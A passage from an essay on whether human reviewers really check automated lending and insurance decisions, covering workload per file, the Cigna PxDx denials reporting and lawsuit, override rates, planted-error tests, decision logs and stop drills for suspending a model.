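| 90% | 19% | 0.90 |
| 95% | 15% | 0.94 |

An AI that succeeds half the time leaves this organisation worse off than no AI, because the person cuts their effort by more than the AI can make up for. The organisation gains only if the AI succeeds more than 90 per cent of the time. These exact numbers depend on a convenient assumption that a person without an AI always does the work. If people's effort responds only weakly to the AI's quality, a better AI is always worth having.

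The paper concludes that a company might deliberately choose a less reliable AI, or one biased towards options its staff dislike, to keep them alert. The lender could hardly justify that to an applicant if the reviewer missed the AI's error on their file. It could instead hide the score until the reviewer has written down a provisional decision. She would then have to read the file without relying on the score, although recording two decisions per file would take longer.

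The theory is too reassuring in one respect. In it, the AI either finds the right answer or gives none, so the person knows when she must decide without its help. A credit model scores every applicant, including those it gets wrong, so the person reviewing its scores gets no such signal.

### Minutes per file

The lender's four reviewers each have 1,600 hours a year for files, which gives them 19.2 minutes per case if they review 20,000 borderline cases. If the lender wanted a person behind every refusal, as California's SB 1120 requires for medical necessity, it might send them 80,000 cases, leaving 4.8 minutes for each. The decision record would look the same, since the same four people would still have the right to overrule the model.

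Suppose a reviewer with 19.2 minutes forms her own view in 80 per cent of cases, and one with 4.8 minutes does so in 30 per cent.

| | 20,000 cases | 80,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per case | 19.2 | 4.8 |
| Assumed chance that the reviewer forms her own view | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Cases a reviewer really decides | 16,000 | 24,000 |
| Cases the model effectively decides, with a reviewer's signature | 4,000 | 56,000 |

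Under the heavier load, 8,000 more applicants would get a person's judgement. But another 56,000 would get a letter signed by someone who had not really judged their case, and they would have no way of knowing.

The link between minutes and E is an assumption. Five minutes may be plenty for an applicant with one salary and a missing payslip, and 20 may be too few for someone with three small businesses. The lender can measure the link by giving reviewers a lighter load on randomly chosen days and comparing how many of the model's mistakes they catch.

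### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The US health insurer Cigna may have given its reviewers far less time than that. In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described Cigna's PxDx system, which checks whether the test or treatment on a claim is on a list that Cigna accepts for the patient's diagnosis. If it isn't, the claim goes to a company doctor for denial. PxDx was already more than ten years old and worked from a list, so the problem does not depend on recent AI.

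According to internal documents that ProPublica reviewed, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 denials took ten seconds.

Each patient could still receive a letter with a doctor's signature. One patient, himself a physician, got such a letter refusing to pay for a $350 blood test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal. An outside reviewer found the test justified, but only seven months after it was done. Few patients would have reached an outside reviewer, since Cigna estimated that only 5 per cent of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

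Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that it created PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews happened after treatment, so nobody went without care. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides summarise their case, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says that its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code and the coverage policy before approving a denial. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

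A short review can be adequate, because checking whether a code appears in a policy takes far less time than judging what a patient needs. The doctor who led the development of PxDx told ProPublica that it simply identified claims Cigna had a right to deny. If the reviewing doctors only had to check codes, a few seconds might be enough. But if Cigna had promised its members that a doctor would judge medical necessity, even an accurate code check would not keep that promise. Former employees said that the doctors did not see patients' records.

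The courts have not settled which account is right. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that at the end of March 2025 a federal judge in California dismissed the claims for denied benefits, finding that no plaintiff had alleged enough facts. He let some plaintiffs pursue claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty, the duty to act in the interests of a plan's members. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) links that decision to Cigna's own requirement that a human doctor evaluate the need for care.

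By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides asked the judge for a schedule that would give them until March 2027 to argue whether the case can proceed as a class action. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. A second proposed class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut, and the lawyers are questioning Cigna's witnesses once for both cases.

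### Evidence on human oversight

Even reviewers with enough time may not improve an AI's decisions. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that people cannot reliably protect the public from an algorithm's errors and biases. Requiring human oversight may do harm, because officials and the public worry less about an algorithm when they believe someone is watching it. Green calls this a loophole that lets agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid accountability for the results.

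A reviewer who catches a third of the errors is better than none if the company would have used the same algorithm anyway. This doesn't hold if the company would have rejected or repaired the algorithm without a reviewer to rely on. If the lender's committee, for example, accepts the model's weakness on short credit histories because "a person looks at the borderline cases", it should have evidence that the person catches those particular errors.

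Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested human oversight of AI with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The professionals made hiring or lending decisions, some with recommendations from an AI that discriminated and others with recommendations from one programmed to be fair. The researchers then interviewed some participants and held workshops with them, experts and policymakers.

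The European Commission reports that the professionals were equally likely to follow the discriminatory AI and the fair one. EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. Making the AI fair reduced gender bias in the final decisions, but some bias remained because of people's own choices.

An earlier account of the study by EU Policy Lab (2024) reports that the participants "largely ignored AI advice", yet they still did not filter out the bad recommendations. Unlike Cigna's doctors, if ProPublica's account is right, these professionals had plenty of real authority, but it did not make their decisions fair. A company therefore needs to know whether its reviewers can tell good advice from bad, as well as whether they ever disagree with it.

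The experiment is a limited guide for the lender because people may behave differently in a study than at a bank, where a manager can ask about a refusal and a bad loan counts against the reviewer. The lender can test its own reviewers on the kind of files it handles.

### Override rates and planted errors

The override rate is the share of cases in which a reviewer departs from the model's recommendation. It is the easiest figure to collect, but it can be badly misleading. The table shows four reviewers who each decide 2,000 cases.

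| Reviewer | Model's mistakes | Overrides | Mistakes corrected | Good recommendations overturned | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs everything | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Overrides at random | 100 | 100 | 5 | 95 | 190 |
| Reads carefully | 100 | 100 | 90 | 10 | 20 |
| Reads carefully, with a better model | 10 | 10 | 9 | 1 | 2 |

The second and third reviewers both override the model 5 per cent of the time, but the second nearly doubles the number of wrong decisions, while the third removes most of them. The fourth catches nine mistakes in ten, but she overrides the model only 0.5 per cent of the time and could be mistaken for a rubber stamp, because a low override rate may simply mean that the model makes few mistakes.

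Planted errors help tell these reviewers apart. The lender could mix 400 test files a year into the reviewers' work, all about invented applicants so that no real applicant gets a wrong answer. In half of them, the recommendation would contain a known mistake, such as an income that doesn't match the payslip. The other half would look just as unusual but have a correct recommendation. Without these correct files, a reviewer who rejected every odd-looking file would get a perfect score. At 19.2 minutes a file, the test would take 128 hours a year, or 2 per cent of the reviewers' time.

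If a reviewer catches 40 of 50 planted mistakes, that is direct evidence that she forms her own view in such cases. But with so few files, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 67 to 89 per cent, so the lender should not rank its reviewers on small differences.

Planted errors can also make reviewers look more reliable than they are. Reviewers may learn to recognise the test files, or the person who writes them may choose mistakes that are easier to find than the model's real ones. The lender can reduce this risk by basing the test files on past mistakes that came to light through complaints or defaults. It should also record what happens after a reviewer overrides the model. If the review manager quietly reverses most overrides, she is the one who decides borderline loans, however many errors the reviewers catch.

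The same count is harder to interpret at committee level. Aghion and Tirole suggest measuring real authority partly by how often bosses overrule their subordinates, but warn that people censor themselves. If the head of credit risk knows that the committee would refuse a very high cut-off, she won't propose one. So if the committee approves every proposal for a year, it may have great influence, or it may never read the papers. The lender could ask her which proposals she dropped or changed before the meeting, and why.

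### Time per case

A system that logs when a reviewer opens and closes each file can reveal the most obvious problem, which is a reviewer going through files faster than anyone could read them, such as 50 in ten seconds.

An average review time can hide large differences between files. A reviewer who spends one minute on half her files and 37.4 minutes on the rest averages 19.2 minutes, exactly the time budget. She may be saving her effort for the hard cases, or she may be approving half the files with little scrutiny. Comparing her time on each file with her results on the planted errors would help to show which.

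Review time is also easy to fake once it becomes a target. If the lender required at least ten minutes per file, a reviewer could open one and do something else until the time had passed. A target for speed may do more damage. ProPublica reports that Cigna's doctors received a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared PxDx cases. When a manager praises the fastest reviewer, reviewers are less likely to stop and think, even if the written rules require independent judgement. The lender would do better to use review times to adjust workloads, not to set bonuses.

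### Logs compared with the record

When a decision leaves a trace in a system, the lender can compare what happened with what its record prescribes. Suppose the provider sends twelve updates in a year and the minutes show that the committee approved all twelve, but the system's log shows that an engineer installed three of them before the vote. The engineer made those three decisions, and the committee confirmed them afterwards.

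Logs record who carried out an action, but someone else may have made the decision. The engineer may have acted on a phone call from the chief executive. If people share a login, the log may even give the wrong name. So after finding the three early installations, the lender still has to ask the engineer why he went ahead.

Shariff proposes to turn such comparisons into a score. The DNA-Coefficient, part of the Authority Resolution Framework, is meant to measure how far an organisation's documented authority differs from the authority people exercise in practice. Shariff would estimate it by comparing decision logs with the documents, mapping who influences whom, and questioning staff in a structured way. A separate audit would cover whoever controls an AI agent's design and permissions. A score would count only after business, technical and governance staff had each confirmed it independently,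 because each group can spot failures the others would miss.

The measure is still untested, and a single score could mislead. Three early installations of a lending model matter more than thirty unauthorised changes to a page's layout, so someone would have to weight the differences by importance. Some differences are harmless or even useful, as when a new reviewer asks an experienced colleague for advice that isn't in the record.

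The framework's five "domains" are the different forms in which the same authority exists. Even without the score, the lender could use them to examine the compliance officer's right to suspend the model.

| Domain | What the lender could check |
|---|---|
| Social | Does the engineer act on her order, or call the head of credit risk first? |
| Business | Does everyone mean the same thing by "suspend"? |
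| Process | Does the written procedure cover nights and holidays? |
| Machine | Can her login restore the previous cut-off? |
| Real world | Do applicants stop getting decisions under the faulty setting? |

### Stop drills

An internal auditor can answer all five questions with one drill. On a Saturday evening, the auditor tells the compliance officer that the gap in approval rates has reached 13 points and starts a clock. The auditor stops the clock when the system is scoring test applications with the previous cut-off.

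The longer it takes to stop a faulty setting, the more applicants are exposed to it. If 800 applications arrive over an eight-hour day, stopping the setting in 15 minutes exposes about 25 applicants. If the compliance officer's login does not work and she needs four hours to reach an engineer, about 400 are exposed. With an auditor present, the drill would also count as the independently observed test that Rosenbacke and colleagues ask for.

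The lender should also test what happens if nobody responds to a warning. It could copy the automatic pause in OpenAI's training guidelines and have its software restore the previous cut-off if a warning goes unanswered for an hour. In one drill, the compliance officer would deliberately ignore the warning.

A successful drill shows that the compliance officer can stop the model, but she might not do so in a real case, when a sales director may complain about lost business. Aghion and Tirole consider a boss who can reverse a project after it has started, but loses something by doing so. She reverses it only if she expects to lose more by letting it run. Similarly, if going back to the old cut-off would cost the lender $20,000 in staff time and lost loans, the compliance officer may tolerate any fault that she expects to cost the lender less. Her estimate may leave out the applicants' losses.

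Real incidents are better evidence than a drill of whether she is willing to act, but there are few of them. The lender could list every time the gap passed ten points and how long she took to act. If she took 15 minutes in the drill but five days over a real gap, the switch works and something else is delaying her, perhaps fear of the chief executive.

### When the reviewer turns out not to decide

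Suppose the lender sends its reviewers 80,000 cases and finds that they catch only 30 per cent of the planted errors. It could hire 12 more people to restore the original 19.2 minutes per case. It would be cheaper to go back to 20,000 cases and send reviewers the kinds of files the model most often gets wrong, instead of those with scores near the cut-off. That would help only if the lender knows where the model fails, which it could learn from the results of past complaints and defaults.

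The lender could also admit that the model decides and take the reviewers' signatures off the letters. Applicants would at least know whom to blame, and the committee could no longer point to a human check that wasn't working. Where the law requires a person with real competence and authority, as the EU AI Act will for high-risk systems, the lender must instead give the reviewers enough time.

Whichever it chooses, it should repeat the planted-error test after every major update from the provider. If Athey and colleagues are right, reviewers who notice that a new version makes fewer mistakes will gradually stop looking for them.
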